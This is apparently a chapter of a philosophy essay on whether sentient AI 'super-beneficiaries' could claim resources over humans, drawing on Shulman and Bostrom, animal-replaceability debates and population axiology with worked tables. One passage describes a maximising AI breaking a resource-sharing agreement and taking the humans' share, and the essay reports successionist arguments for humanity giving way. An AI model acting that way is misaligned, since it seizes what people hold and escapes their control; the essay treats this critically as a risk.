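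Shulman and Bostrom list nine ways in which digital minds might become super-beneficiaries. A digital mind would be cheaper to support because it needs no house or medicine, and it might fit thousands of years of experience into one calendar year because computer hardware switches millions of times faster than our neurons fire. Human pleasures evolved to fade through boredom and habit, and Shulman and Bostrom suggest that evolution also favored making our worst pains stronger than our best pleasures. A few moments in a fire can end an animal's chances of reproducing, while no single meal can improve them by nearly as much. Engineers could design minds without these limits. If well-being consists in getting what one wants, they could also build minds with wants that are very easy to satisfy, such as a wish that there be at least fourteen stars.

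The last example is as much a problem for the theory of well-being behind it as for humanity. Few people would give up their homes to a billion machines that are glad about the number of stars. Shulman and Bostrom acknowledge that some theories count only reasonable preferences, or only those that come with suitable feelings. But low running costs, another of the nine routes, would matter on almost any theory.

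*Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds' (2020)*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects that Shulman and Bostrom's paper conflates a single being with an unusually strong claim and a large number of beings. The paper defines a super-beneficiary as an individual that is unusually good at turning resources into its own well-being, but the first route it lists is rapid copying, which produces many beings. The difference matters if small benefits to many cannot justify ruining one person's life. Someone who holds that view can refuse to let a human die so that a million AIs each get a moment's pleasure, but it is harder for them to refuse if the AIs would die without the resources. Shulman and Bostrom ask what we should do if the energy that keeps one human alive for a month could keep ten digital minds going for a year, which is 120 months of digital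 life in total.

Does equal consideration require us to give such beings everything? A small case shows that it does not do so on its own. Suppose a human and a sentient AI share a supply of 11 units of power. The human gets 1 unit of welfare from each unit of power, and the AI gets 10. We count a unit of welfare the same whoever has it. Three rules for dividing the power give very different results:

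| Rule | Power to human | Power to AI | Human's welfare | AI's welfare | Total welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Make total welfare as large as possible | 0 | 11 | 0 | 110 | 110 |
| Make the two equally well off | 10 | 1 | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| Leave each with what it owns (here 6 and 5) | 6 | 5 | 6 | 50 | 56 |

The first rule leaves the human with no power. The second, which is based on how well each of them fares rather than on the sum, gives her almost all the power because she needs more of it to reach the same level of welfare. Under the third, neither can take the other's share, however much they would benefit from it. All three rules are species-neutral. If we swap the labels, so that the human is the one who gains 10 units of welfare from each unit of power, the first rule gives her all the power.

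In the earlier painkiller case, the pig should get the dose when its pain is worse. This choice gives the most relief and also helps the one who is worse off, and neither of them owned the drug, so the case does not show that we have a duty to maximise. With super-beneficiaries, providing the most benefit conflicts with helping the worst-off, and the principle that like interests get like weight does not settle which aim to follow. The argument for dispossession depends on adding a duty to maximise to that principle.

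Shulman and Bostrom acknowledge that, under simple utilitarianism, if super-beneficiaries exist, we ought to transfer all resources to them and let humanity perish once we are no longer useful. They contrast this with theories on which giving away one's own possessions is generous but not required, and taking other people's is forbidden. Singer is a utilitarian, so he cannot treat the rule against taking other people's possessions as a basic principle. But a person can accept his argument against speciesism without accepting the rest of his ethics.

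The case also leaves out that a human's first unit of power may be worth much more to her than the rest because it keeps her alive, which can protect her even from a maximiser. If that unit is worth 50 units of welfare to her, total welfare is highest when she gets it and the AI gets the other ten. A maximiser will let her die only if the same unit would do even more good elsewhere, which is why digital lives that take little power to sustain are such a threat to her.

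Property rights give people only partial protection, because people also depend on public money. A government might pay everyone a basic income after AI has taken most jobs. If digital citizens have an equal claim to it and can copy themselves, an equal payment would soon fall below what a human needs to survive. A payment based on equal benefit would go mostly to the minds that are cheapest to run. Shulman and Bostrom think that avoiding these outcomes would take some combination of favouring humans and limiting how fast digital minds reproduce.

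Limits on AI reproduction need not be speciesist. Shulman and Bostrom ask us to imagine that people could pour garden waste into a machine and get a baby every few minutes. Governments would surely introduce quotas or make would-be parents put up enough money to support the children. Limits on AIs pass the label-swapping test if we would impose the same limits on humans who could reproduce that quickly.

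A different part of their paper offers a compromise. They compare three ways of dividing all the resources of a future that has grown astronomically rich with the help of digital minds:

- Humans get everything.
- Super-beneficiaries get everything.
- Super-beneficiaries get 99.99% and humans get 0.01%.

Future resources could go entirely to humans, entirely to sentient AIs, or 99.99% to AIs and 0.01% to humans. To someone who wants to maximise total welfare, the third option is about 99.99% as good as the second. To an ordinary human, it might be at least 90% as good as the first, because 0.01% of those resources would be many times everything we have now, and people benefit less from each further increase in wealth. Before anyone knows which moral theory is right or who will hold power, it makes sense for both sides to prefer the third option to a gamble on winning everything.

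But even with these numbers, the AIs might not keep the agreement afterwards. A strict maximiser could always do slightly better by taking the last 0.01%, and the humans would be too weak to stop it. Shulman and Bostrom call this the greater challenge. They suggest creating a large majority of contented digital minds that want to uphold the arrangement. They also discuss whether reserving a share for humans would be fair, comparing it to the way societies support minorities with costly needs. Their examples include disabled people, white rhinos and the British Royal Family.

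The argument that super-beneficiaries should replace humans may also favour insects. Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong start from the utilitarian idea that we owe beings concern in proportion to their capacity for pleasure and pain, and suppose that an insect has a millionth of a human's capacity. There are about ten million trillion insects, so together they would have the capacity of ten trillion humans, more than a thousand times as many as are alive. If capacity for welfare decides who gets the Earth, insects may long have had a stronger claim to it than humans. A successionist could reply that insects may live mostly unhappy lives, or that AIs would use the same resources better. Still, the insect argument makes most people doubt the maximising premise, and they have the same reason to doubt it when the beneficiaries are machines.

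### Whether any AI is sentient now

All this assumes sentient AIs, and nobody knows whether there are any. Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong begin their 2026 review by admitting how little anyone knows about what consciousness is, which things have it or how to test for it. One book they discuss, Jonathan Birch's *The Edge of Sentience*, calls a system a "sentience candidate" if it has a realistic chance of being sentient and ignoring that chance would be irresponsible. Birch includes AI systems that have the features some leading theories associate with sentience. Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong doubt that anyone can reliably tell which systems qualify, since even a chess program weighs one value against another, presumably without feeling anything.

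Van Belle says that only a minority of AI researchers think today's language models might be sentient. In the interview that Qureshi and Wiblin published for 80,000 Hours, Mogensen gives reasons to think current models lack the emotions that real desires may require. But he also questions whether sentience is the right test. A being with desires might have a welfare even if it had no conscious experiences, and a being that could reflect on its goals and direct its own life might deserve some respect even if nothing could benefit or harm it. If so, AIs could have claims on us even if they fail Singer's test.

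There might be no fact about whether a computer feels pain. Mogensen imagines a man who looks out each morning at a distant shape on a mountainside and thinks, "It's one of those again". The shape has always been a deer, but one day it is a robot deer. The man's thought is then neither clearly true nor clearly false, because he never settled what "one of those" meant. Our concept of pain may be just as unsettled when we apply it to a computer.

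We know that living people have interests, so doubts about whether AIs are sentient make the case for replacing people much weaker. But someone who maximises expected welfare, which means weighting each possible outcome by its probability, still has a case for replacement. Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong imagine humans living modestly as janitors on a planet covered with server farms that have a 1% chance of hosting a hundred trillion blissful AIs. The expected number of blissful AIs is a trillion, over a hundred times the number of people alive. Caution doesn't settle the question, because we could be cautious about neglecting AIs that may be sentient or about sacrificing people for AIs that may not be. Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong see no reason to put one kind of caution first in every case.

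### Declining to create beings with costly claims

If sentient super-beneficiaries would have such strong claims once they existed, we might prefer not to build them. Shulman and Bostrom attribute a similar argument to the philosopher Nicholas Agar, who opposed creating "posthumans" with greater moral status, power or potential for well-being, partly because humans would have to give way to them.

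James Hughes, a bioethicist, was one of the four defenders of human enhancement whom Agar criticised by name in 2010. In *Agar Was Right, Just Not About Posthumans*, Hughes (2026) still rejects Agar's argument about enhanced humans, who would arrive one at a time and remain somebody's daughter or neighbour. But he now thinks the argument works against alien machine minds. He writes that nothing obliges us to create beings that will replace, absorb or govern us. He still argues, as he has for decades, that we should extend moral concern beyond humans, but in his view this does not mean letting newcomers murder or subjugate those already included.

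Hughes proposes a "conservative immigration policy for machines", under which democratic governments would decide whether and how AIs with wills of their own come into being. If machines with real interests did arrive, governments would examine their values and behaviour and extend their legal status as they earned trust. Hughes acknowledges the irony, since he supports very open immigration for humans. His reason for the difference is that we know what human migrants are like, while even the people who build machine minds admit they do not understand them. This argument rests mostly on our ignorance of machine minds, not on species. He says a cognitively enhanced elephant would be far more likely to fit into our society than a machine.

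The comparison with immigration understates his case in one way. A migrant turned away at the border still exists and may go back to poverty or danger, while an AI that nobody builds never exists to face such harm. Declining to create it is more like declining to make a promise because it would be hard to keep, which usually wrongs nobody, even though breaking the promise would wrong the other person. A couple who decide against having a third child because they could not give it enough attention are taking seriously the claims that child would have.

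In another way the comparison is too generous to Hughes. A sentient machine's interests deserve equal consideration as soon as it exists, whether or not it has earned our trust. A government might reasonably grant it legal status in stages, making it wait for the vote, or keep it away from weapons and power stations, as it would with a human whose intentions nobody could verify. But it could not treat the machine's suffering as less important in the meantime.

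Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong raise the possibility that we have a duty to create such beings anyway. If rationality, emotional depth and artistic greatness are what put humans above other animals, they write, perhaps we should create beings who have more of them, and then bow out. But this goes beyond the claim that greater capacities bring greater moral weight. A person could believe that a superior AI should be rescued from a fire before her and still deny that anyone has to build one. She may even have more reason not to build one, since it would take priority over people in a rescue.

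A middle course is to create AIs whose claims would not conflict with ours. Shulman and Bostrom consider designing digital minds that sincerely want to respect the rights and privileges of existing humans. We would be uneasy about genetically engineering children to be devoted to their parents, but Shulman and Bostrom reply that an AI has no natural preferences for its makers to leave alone, since programmers have to give it some, and that careful design might avoid the inner conflict we would fear in such a child. This reply is reasonable, but it would not excuse building minds that happily accept being deprived of resources, because their contentment could hide other interests that their makers were neglecting.

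The freedom to decline lasts only until a sentient AI exists. Companies are already training and running systems whose sentience nobody can confirm or rule out, so a company could create a being with interests without realising it. If that happened, the company would be like parents who had not planned to have a child, and the burden of caring for the AI would no longer be a reason to have nothing to do with it.

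## How animal ethics has treated animals that do not yet exist

Long before anyone worried about sentient machines, people argued about whether it is good to create farm animals. The argument began as a defence of eating them.

### The pig and the demand for bacon

The English essayist Leslie Stephen claimed in an 1896 book that kindness to animals was the weakest argument for vegetarianism. "The pig has a stronger interest than anyone in the demand for bacon," he wrote, because without that demand there would be no pigs. Singer spells out the reasoning in *Practical Ethics*. On this argument, meat eaters cause one animal's death, but their demand also leads farmers to breed another, and the pleasure in the second animal's life makes up for what the first one lost.

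Henry Salt, who campaigned for animals, was attacking this argument by December of the same year. In his *The Philosopher and the Pig* (1896), the pig replies that nobody consulted it about entering the world, "nor did I purchase life on condition of my own butchery". Salt's *The Logic of Vegetarianism* (1899) presents the dispute as a dialogue between a vegetarian and a "sophist" who borrows Stephen's words. The vegetarian first objects that the argument would excuse slavery, cannibalism or anything else, provided we bred the victims for the purpose. The sophist replies that he is assuming the animals live happily and die painlessly, and the vegetarian answers that farmers and butchers provide neither a happy life nor a painless death.

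The vegetarian then makes a more basic objection. Existence may be pleasant or unpleasant, but non-existence is "nothing at all", so we cannot compare the two and call one an improvement. To illustrate the mistake, Salt recalls an 1883 House of Commons debate on pigeon-shooting. Sir Herbert Maxwell, defending the sport, asked whether an opponent would prefer, as a blue rock pigeon, a short and happy life with a violent end or no life at all. W. E. Forster replied that this was hard to imagine, because Maxwell was asking about a pigeon that had not yet been born.

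Salt's best-known version is the essay "Logic of the Larder", in *The Humanities of Diet* (1914). He argues that a living person may be glad to have lived but must exist before judging that, and that anyone who argues "as if from the abyss of the non-existent" is talking nonsense. When Dean Inge, a churchman, revived the pig argument in the 1920s, Salt replied in *A Metaphysic of the Larder* (1923) that "of non-existence we can predicate nothing".

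This is an early form of the category-error objection. Salt held that a being must exist before anything can make it better or worse off. According to the objection, a being must exist at some time before anyone can discount its interests. But Salt was denying that we do a pig a favour by breeding it, whereas the objection is that we do not discount a machine's interests by not building it. The second claim is easier to defend. Even if breeding a happy pig benefits the pig, it does not follow that not breeding it deprives anyone of anything, because then no pig exists to be deprived.

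Writing in The New York Review of Books in 1990, Singer credited Salt with the first serious discussion of the pig argument but raised a difficulty for his stronger claim. Suppose a couple know that any child they conceive will suffer great pain for six months and then die. If we cannot benefit beings by creating them, it seems that we cannot harm them by creating them either, so the couple would not harm the child by conceiving it. Salt, who devoted his life to reducing suffering, would surely have rejected that conclusion. He could have replied that the child will exist and suffer, which is reason enough not to conceive it, but he would then have to explain why the happiness of a happy child is no reason to conceive one.

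*The Replaceability Argument in the Ethics of Animal Husbandry* distinguishes two ways in which a good life might offset an early death. The animals themselves might be better off with short, happy lives than with none, or the world might be better for containing those lives, even if being born does not benefit the animals. Salt's reply applies only to the first claim. Someone who defends Stephen's argument with the second needs to compare only a world with the pig and a world without it, not the pig's existence with its non-existence.

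### Singer's changes of mind

In the first edition of *Animal Liberation* (1975), Singer sided with Salt. He wrote that Stephen's argument required us to believe that we can benefit a being that does not exist, and that this was nonsense. By the 1990 edition he was less sure, because of cases like conceiving a child who will be miserable. If this harms the child, he saw no easy way to deny that conceiving a happy child benefits it. In *Animal Liberation Now* (2023), he still doubts whether creating happy animals is good, and whether it can justify killing them.

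In the first edition of *Practical Ethics* (1979), Singer argued that animals with no self-awareness are replaceable, meaning that the loss of one can be made good by creating another with an equally good life. McMahan (2025), in *Are animals – and persons – morally "replaceable"?*, recounts that by 1985 Singer had accepted that the idea must also apply to humans at the same mental level, including newborn babies. Singer received far more abuse for this than for anything he had said about hens.

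Singer's discussion depends on a distinction between two kinds of utilitarianism. On the total view, the best outcome is the one with the largest sum of welfare, and it makes no difference whether we increase the sum by making existing beings happier or by adding happy beings. On the prior existence view, we should do what is best for those beings who exist already or will exist whatever we choose. The name is slightly misleading, because a child who will be born next year regardless of our decision counts in full. Beings who will exist only if we choose one option do not count. (Philosophers have proposed other views, such as ranking outcomes by average welfare, but these two were the ones that mattered to the dispute about animals.)

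Singer at first tentatively suggested applying the total view to beings who are sentient but not self-aware, and the prior existence view to those who are self-aware. In *Peter Singer on Why Persons are Irreplaceable*, Persson (1995) notes that Singer later dropped this suggestion and, in the preface to the second edition of *Practical Ethics*, listed this as one of two significant changes in his underlying ethical views.

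By the third edition (2011), Singer considered the prior existence view clearly inadequate, partly because of an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit. A pregnant woman can take a harmless pill to cure a condition that would make her child's life worse, though still worth living. Another woman is about to conceive, and any child she conceives now will have the same condition, but if she waits three months she will have a different child without it. If the first woman doesn't take the pill and the second doesn't wait, Singer thinks they do equal wrong. But the second woman's child has no complaint, since that child would never have existed if she had waited. Explaining what she did wrong seems to require considering the better life another child would have had, which the prior existence view does not allow.

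The example is not enough to support Singer's argument. McMahan points out that the second woman will have one child either way, so she is only choosing which child to have. When we replace an animal, we choose between letting an existing individual live and creating an additional one. Suppose we could either save a 20-year-old woman, who would then live to 80, or create someone who would live to 60. Either choice adds 60 years of good life, but it is hard to believe that we have as much reason to create the new person as to save the woman. We can therefore accept that possible children matter when we choose which one to have without accepting that creating one makes up for a death.

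### Replacing a hen, and replacing a person

Suppose a hen has four good years ahead of her, each worth 10 units of welfare. A farmer kills her painlessly in her sleep and replaces her with a chick that he would not otherwise have had room to hatch. The chick will have four equally good years. Assume that the other hens do not notice.

On the total view, replacing the hen with the chick makes no difference in itself, since there are 40 units of welfare ahead either way. If the farmer enjoys eating the hen, the total goes up slightly, so he was right to kill her. On the prior existence view, only the hen's 40 units count, because the chick will not exist unless the farmer kills the hen. Killing her therefore loses 40 units of welfare, and is justified only if he gains more than that from eating her.

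Suppose that, instead of a hen, the one killed is a sleeping woman of forty with forty good years ahead of her, and that killing her would allow someone to create a new person with forty equally good years. If happiness is all that counts, the total view again implies that her death is no overall loss. The prior existence view again counts everything she would lose but nothing the new person would gain.

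In the third edition of *Practical Ethics*, Singer gives different answers for the hen and the woman. He was then a preference utilitarian, so he judged actions mainly by how far they satisfy or frustrate what beings want. By that standard, the woman's wish to go on living protects her, as it protects any self-aware being. If the hen has no wants about her future, the chick's pleasures can replace hers.

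| View | A new hen replaces a hen | A new person replaces a person |
|---|---|---|
| Total view, counting only happiness | No loss | No loss |
| Prior existence view | Loss of the first hen's remaining happiness | Loss of the first person's remaining happiness |
| Singer in 2011 | No loss, if the hen wants nothing for her future | A loss that the new person does not make up |

All three views are species-neutral, since even Singer's depends on what a being can want and not on its species.

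Real hens may not fit the example. Allegri (2025), in *Peter Singer's Animal Ethics*, cites research in which chickens learned to wait 22 seconds for more food instead of pecking a coloured button at once for a little. The philosopher Lori Gruen, commenting on Singer's chapter, argues that a hen crossing a road already wants something she can get only by staying alive, so killing her halfway frustrates that want even if she has no concept of death. Singer conceded in his reply to Gruen that such killings are wrong, so hens that look even 22 seconds ahead may fall outside the group he considers replaceable.

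Singer's protection for people is also weaker than it looks. He allows other people's preferences to outweigh a person's desire to live, and the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart asked why new preferences that we create and then satisfy could not outweigh it too. Singer replied that creating a preference in order to satisfy it has no value in itself. We do not make ourselves thirsty just because there is plenty of water. He compared an unsatisfied preference to a debt in a ledger, and satisfying it only cancels the debt. On this view, a new person's satisfied desires only bring the ledger back to zero, so they cannot outweigh the desires of the person who died.

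But nobody gets everything they want, so on this account every life has slightly negative value overall, and it would have been better if none of us had been born. To avoid that conclusion, Singer added a second kind of value, which does not depend on preferences. He asks us to compare a universe without sentient life to one in which several billion people enjoy love, friendship, knowledge and beauty, though they die with some desires unfulfilled. He thinks the second universe is obviously better, and says its value lies in the lives themselves.

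McMahan argues that this addition undoes the protection. For having children to be permissible, the good in a new life must be able to outweigh that life's own unfulfilled desires. If it can, then the good in enough new lives can also outweigh one existing person's unfulfilled desire to go on living. One new person might not make up for the woman of forty, but a thousand might. Singer could reply that no amount of this good ever outweighs a frustrated preference, but then having children would be wrong again. McMahan himself rejects utilitarianism. He holds that there is a strong constraint against killing people, which the good of creating others will never override in practice.

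The problem of numbers matters for AI, because successionists who appeal to welfare usually expect a great many machines.

### Why speciesism does not settle it

Singer treats the choice between the total view and the prior existence view as separate from his case against speciesism. In *Practical Ethics*, he says that whether utilitarians who care only about pleasure should accept Stephen's argument depends on whose good they count, and both answers he offers are species-neutral. He ends the discussion by stressing that the interests of merely conscious animals still count while they live, even if the animals are replaceable. Whether to create more animals is a further question. Hopster observes that Singer's position on speciesism has stayed essentially the same for decades, while he has at different times rejected, accepted and doubted the value of creating happy animals. His position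 on speciesism therefore does not determine his view on creating them.

Speciesism enters the discussion as a test of consistency. Singer imagines parents who have their child cloned as a source of organs. The clones' makers alter them so that their minds never develop beyond infancy, and the clones live happily, like well-cared-for babies, until surgeons painlessly kill them. Someone using Stephen's argument could say that nobody has a stronger interest in the demand for organs than the clones, since without it they would not exist. Anyone who uses replaceability to defend eating pigs but objects to the organ farm has to find a difference other than species. Avoiding speciesism requires us to give the same answer about pigs and clones with similar minds, but we could do that by accepting both practices or by rejecting both.

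Singer also draws a conclusion close to successionism from Stephen's argument. If it is good to create happy lives, it is presumably good for the planet to hold as many happy beings as it can, and small animals need much less food and space than people. The argument then implies that we should eliminate almost all humans to make room for far more happy mice. Meat eaters might find some reason to prefer creating happy people to creating happy mice, but that would not justify eating meat, because most farmland can feed more people with plants than with animals. Singer raises the mice as a problem for defenders of meat, but they are also a problem for a successionist who relies on the total view, as much as the ten million trillion insects were.

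### Cups and their contents

The American philosopher Tom Regan, who with Singer founded modern animal ethics, thought that replaceability revealed a fault in utilitarianism. He said that utilitarians see an individual as a cup holding sweet and bitter liquids, where only the liquids have value. If one cup breaks, another can replace it, provided that no sweet liquid is lost. Regan held that animals with beliefs, memories, desires and a welfare of their own, which he called subjects-of-a-life, have value in themselves, and that we must not sacrifice one of them to increase the total good. As Hopster notes, Regan also used the term "speciesism", which shows that a person can condemn speciesism without being a utilitarian.

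Singer accepts the comparison up to a point. He says the total view treats sentient beings as if they were receptacles for something valuable, but he warns against taking the image too seriously, because pleasure cannot exist apart from a conscious being, whereas a liquid can exist outside a cup. That is true, but it does not answer Regan's objection. Even though some being must have the pleasure, on the total view it does not matter which one does.

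The same complaint arises over pets. Singer wrote a dialogue with his daughter about their dog, Max, in which he asks what would be wrong with killing Max painlessly and getting a puppy. He says the family's grief would be a side effect of the killing, not what makes it wrong. United Poultry Concerns' *Can Killing an Animal Be Compensated For* objects that this reasoning treats Max himself as a side effect of his own death and ignores the betrayal of his trust. The campaigners have a point, since most people who think it wrong to kill Max would say this is because of what it does to him.

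The philosopher Tatjana Višak turns Salt's reply into a version of utilitarianism. She argues that welfare matters because it is good for someone, and that a being who never exists has no level of welfare, not even zero, so coming into existence cannot make anyone better off. A utilitarian who accepts this will adopt the prior existence view and conclude that even a hen with no sense of her future is irreplaceable. Death deprives the hen of good years, but the chick that replaces her would not have been deprived of anything by never existing. McMahan agrees that utilitarian theories make people replaceable by counting created lives, whether they measure happiness or preferences. But he finds the prior existence view unacceptable because it gives us no reason, apart from effects on others, to avoid creating a being whose whole life would be misery.

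*Against Animal Replaceability* tries to reach Višak's conclusion without giving up the total view. It argues that a good can make up for a bad act only if the act itself brings about that good. Killing a hen does not produce a chick. The farmer has to do something else to produce one, so the chick's happiness is a consequence of the two acts together and cannot justify the first. This argument works well against a farmer who kills a hen and then considers whether to replace her. It is less convincing when he has planned both acts from the start, because he can say he is choosing between two whole plans, and on the total view there is nothing wrong with the plan that includes the killing.

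### Whether there should be any dogs

These disputes are mainly about killing, but the question of which animals should exist also arises without it. Gary Francione, an American legal scholar, argues that every sentient animal has a right not to be property, so we should care for the domesticated animals already alive and stop breeding more. He would end the keeping of pets as well as farming. In a 2016 essay, he and Anna Charlton, who live with rescued dogs, wrote that if only two dogs were left in the world, they would not let the dogs breed, even if every puppy could be sure of a loving home. They argue that people have bred dogs to be compliant and to depend on us for food, water, exercise and company, and that it is wrong to keep producing animals in that condition, however kindly we treat them.

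In *Zoopolis* (2011), Sue Donaldson and Will Kymlicka agree that domestication was unjust and that people must stop exploiting animals, but they deny that the remedy is for domesticated animals to die out. They compare the case to slavery in America, where justice required that the descendants of enslaved Africans become equal citizens, and where it would have been monstrous to propose that enslaved Africans have no descendants. Donaldson and Kymlicka want domesticated animals to become fellow citizens of a kind, with human representatives to speak for their interests. They do not think dependence is degrading, since all of us depend on others for much of our lives. They also point out that preventing every domesticated animal from breeding would require sterilising or confining the animals now alive. They would accept some limits on breeding, but only ones that take the animals' interests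 into account.

Francione appeals to the condition future dogs would be in if people bred them, while Donaldson and Kymlicka appeal to the freedom of living animals and to what humans owe the communities they created. Neither side argues that unborn dogs have a claim to exist. Both could give a dog's interests the same weight as a human's similar interests and still disagree about whether dogs should exist in two hundred years.

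These writers share a principle but differ over identifiable further premises. Singer thinks that good lives may have a value that does not depend on anyone's preferences, while Višak thinks that welfare has value only for beings who exist anyway. Francione thinks that dependence on humans wrongs dogs, and Donaldson and Kymlicka think that it need not. Their disagreement alone would not prove that the shared principle leaves open whom to create, because some of them may have misunderstood it. But a person could change her mind about any of these premises without giving any existing animal's pain more or less weight. This is good evidence for the weak version of the category-error objection, on which the argument against speciesism cannot settle whom to create unless it is combined with another principle.

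It also casts doubt on premise 4 of the transfer argument. If preferring a future without certain beings automatically discounted their interests, Francione would be discounting the interests of dogs, although he thinks a dog has as strong a right as a person not to be property. He objects to breeding any sentient being for dependence, and this objection would apply equally to humans bred to be obedient. Someone who gave living dogs every protection, but wanted no more dogs because he thought their happiness was worthless, would seem much more prejudiced, even though no unborn dog would be worse off for his attitude.

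## Comparing futures with different inhabitants

If we accept equal consideration, we can weigh interests fairly once we know whose they are. But a human future and an AI future would contain different beings, probably in very different numbers, so to say which is better we need a way of comparing whole populations, which philosophers call a population axiology. Agreeing on how to weigh the interests of a fixed group does not give us one, as Greaves explains in *Population axiology*. Suppose we agree that when the same people exist either way, the outcome with more total welfare is better. That outcome also has the higher average welfare, because the number of people is the same. Two people could therefore agree about every such case and still disagree about whether the total or the average matters when the numbers differ.

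### Four ways to value a population

Let w₁, w₂, …, wₙ stand for the lifetime welfare of the n beings who will live if we choose a given option. A life at zero is neither good nor bad for the one who lives it, and a life above zero is worth living. Four views then value the option as follows:

- Total view: w₁ + w₂ + … + wₙ
- Average view: (w₁ + w₂ + … + wₙ) ÷ n
- Critical-level view: (w₁ − c) + (w₂ − c) + … + (wₙ − c), where c is a fixed level above zero
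- Prior existence view: the sum of w for only those beings who will exist whichever option we choose

Singer compared the total and prior existence views when he asked whether a new hen could replace a dead one. On the critical-level view, a new life improves the world only if its welfare is above a critical level, c. A life with welfare between zero and c is worth living for the one who has it, but adding it makes the world slightly worse.

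### Ten billion more humans or forty billion AIs

Suppose eight billion humans are alive, and each will have a welfare of 50 whatever we do. Under option H, ten billion more humans will come to exist, each also with a welfare of 50. Under option A, forty billion sentient AIs will come to exist instead, each with a welfare of 40, which is still a good life. The sums below are in billions.

| View | Option H | Option A | Better option |
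|---|---|---|---|
| Total | 18 × 50 = 900 | 8 × 50 + 40 × 40 = 2,000 | A |
| Average | 900 ÷ 18 = 50 | 2,000 ÷ 48 ≈ 41.7 | H |
| Critical level of 45 | 18 × 5 = 90 | 8 × 5 − 40 × 5 = −160 | H |
| Prior existence | 8 × 50 = 400 | 8 × 50 = 400 | Neither |

All four views are species-neutral. They depend on how many beings there are, how well off they are and, for the prior existence view, whether they will exist regardless, but not on what the beings are made of. If we swap the labels on the new beings, so that the choice is between ten billion AIs at 50 and forty billion humans at 40, the human future is better on the total view and the AI future is better on the average and critical-level views.

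The average and critical-level views are not biased towards humans either. If we return to the original labels and raise the AIs' welfare from 40 to 60, option A is better on the total view (2,800 to 900), the average view (58.3 to 50) and the critical-level view (640 to 90). The options still tie on the prior existence view. Someone who opposes speciesism can therefore consistently prefer H, prefer A or be indifferent, depending on how she values populations and how well off she expects the AIs to be.

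The next two cases each start with AIs at 40 and make one change. In the first, someone counts each AI's welfare at a quarter of its real level because it is a machine, so 40 counts as 10. In the second, she counts AI welfare in full, but option A lowers each living human's welfare by 10 points, perhaps because AIs take over work that people valued. The figure for H comes first in each pair.

| View | AI welfare counted at a quarter | Option A costs each living human 10 |
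|---|---|---|
| Total | H (900 to 800) | A (900 to 1,920) |
| Average | H (50 to 16.7) | H (50 to 40) |
| Critical level of 45 | H (90 to −1,360) | H (90 to −240) |
| Prior existence | Neither (400 to 400) | H (400 to 320) |

The discount changes the verdict only on the total view, where any weight below about 31% makes H better. On that view, the happiness that possible humans would have is a reason to create them. Someone who accepts this but counts the same happiness for less in a machine, because it is a machine, breaks the rule that like interests get like weight. So the argument against speciesism is compatible with every verdict in the first table, but it rules out using this discount to favor H on the total view.

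A person could also prefer H because she doubts that the AIs would feel anything. Suppose she thinks there is only one chance in four that they would. The welfare she expects from them is then a quarter of 1,600, or 400, so she also arrives at 900 to 800, even though she values a machine's happiness as much as a human's. To tell whether she is prejudiced against machines, we have to ask why she uses the figure of a quarter, because her preference for H and her arithmetic would be the same either way.

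The loss to living humans breaks the tie on the prior existence view but hardly matters on the total view. Even if every living human lost all 50 points under option A, its total would be 1,600, still far more than 900. Someone who holds the total view and wants to protect living people needs a separate rule against harming them.

Strictly speaking, the average view should cover everyone who ever lives, including the dead, and it may then favour A over H. Suppose a hundred billion people have already lived, with an average welfare of 10. The average is then about 16.1 under H and 20.3 under A, so A is better. *Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds* (Tarsney and Thomas 2020) shows that when enough beings exist whom our choice does not affect, many views of this kind agree with one on which each life contributes separately to the value of the world. Here the average view works much like a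 critical-level view with the level set at 10, the average for past people, and AIs at 40 are well above that level.

### What each view makes us accept

The best-known objection to the total view is Derek Parfit's repugnant conclusion. The total view implies that for any population, however happy, some larger population would be better even if everyone in it had a life barely worth living. Suppose a third option, Z, adds 600 billion AIs with a welfare of 1. Each might have a life with only slightly more pleasure than suffering. With the living humans, the total is 1,000, so Z is better than H. The example is less far-fetched for AIs than for humans, because software is easy to copy, and someone with a fixed supply of computing power might have to choose between many barely happy minds and fewer happier ones.

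The other views avoid preferring Z to H here, but they have implications that are at least as hard to accept. Suppose we must add to the eight billion humans at 50 either forty billion AIs at 40 or one billion AIs at −10, whose lives are bad for them. The average view favors adding the miserable AIs, because they lower the average only to 43.3, while the happy ones lower it to 41.7. The critical-level view also favors adding the miserable AIs, valuing that outcome at −15 and the other at −160. Philosophers call this the sadistic conclusion. On the prior existence view, the two options are equally good, and would remain so even with forty billion miserable AIs.

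Lowering the critical level avoids this result in some cases, but it makes the view more like the total view. In the original choice, A becomes better than H once the level drops below about 36.7. Some philosophers replace the single level with a range. *Critical Levels, Critical Ranges, and Imprecise Exchange Rates in Population Axiology* describes the population that results from adding a life within the range as incommensurable with the original, meaning that neither is better and they are not equally good. Suppose the range runs from 20 to 50, and we call one future better than another only if it is better at every level in the range. Then neither H nor A is better, which may be accurate but doesn't help anyone who has to choose between them.

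Greaves reports several proofs that no population axiology can satisfy all the conditions in certain sets, even though each condition seems compelling on its own. Whichever view we adopt, we have to give up something that looked obvious. This weakens any argument that assumes the total view, as well as arguments for a human future that assume the average view.

One response is to divide our confidence among the views and weigh what is at stake on each by how likely we think it is to be true. Greaves and Ord show in *Moral uncertainty about population axiology* that as the number of lives grows, this policy pushes us towards the options that are best on the total and critical-level views, even if we think those views are probably wrong. In our example, A is better by 1,100 on the total view, but H is better by 250 on the critical-level view. If we consider only these two views and measure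 value on the same scale for both, the policy favours A if we give the total view more than about a 19% chance of being true. A successionist might welcome this result, but it also shows that when the numbers are large, our choice can depend on a view we think is probably false.

### Making people happy and making happy people

All these calculations assume that we can add possible beings' welfare to a sum, or at least compare sums that contain it. Many people think this assumption is mistaken. The philosopher Jan Narveson wrote in 1973, "We are in favour of making people happy, but neutral about making happy people." Greaves's class handout *Week 3* (2015) lists another of his slogans, that morality is about "how we treat whatever people there are". This idea is close to the category-error objection.

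Few people are neutral about creating miserable people, however. Narveson first discussed a more limited idea in 1967, later called the procreation asymmetry. It holds that we have a strong moral reason not to create a person whose life would foreseeably not be worth living, but no moral reason to create someone just because her life would be worth living. Applied to machines, this means that an AI's expected suffering is a strong reason not to build it, but its expected happiness is not a reason to build it.

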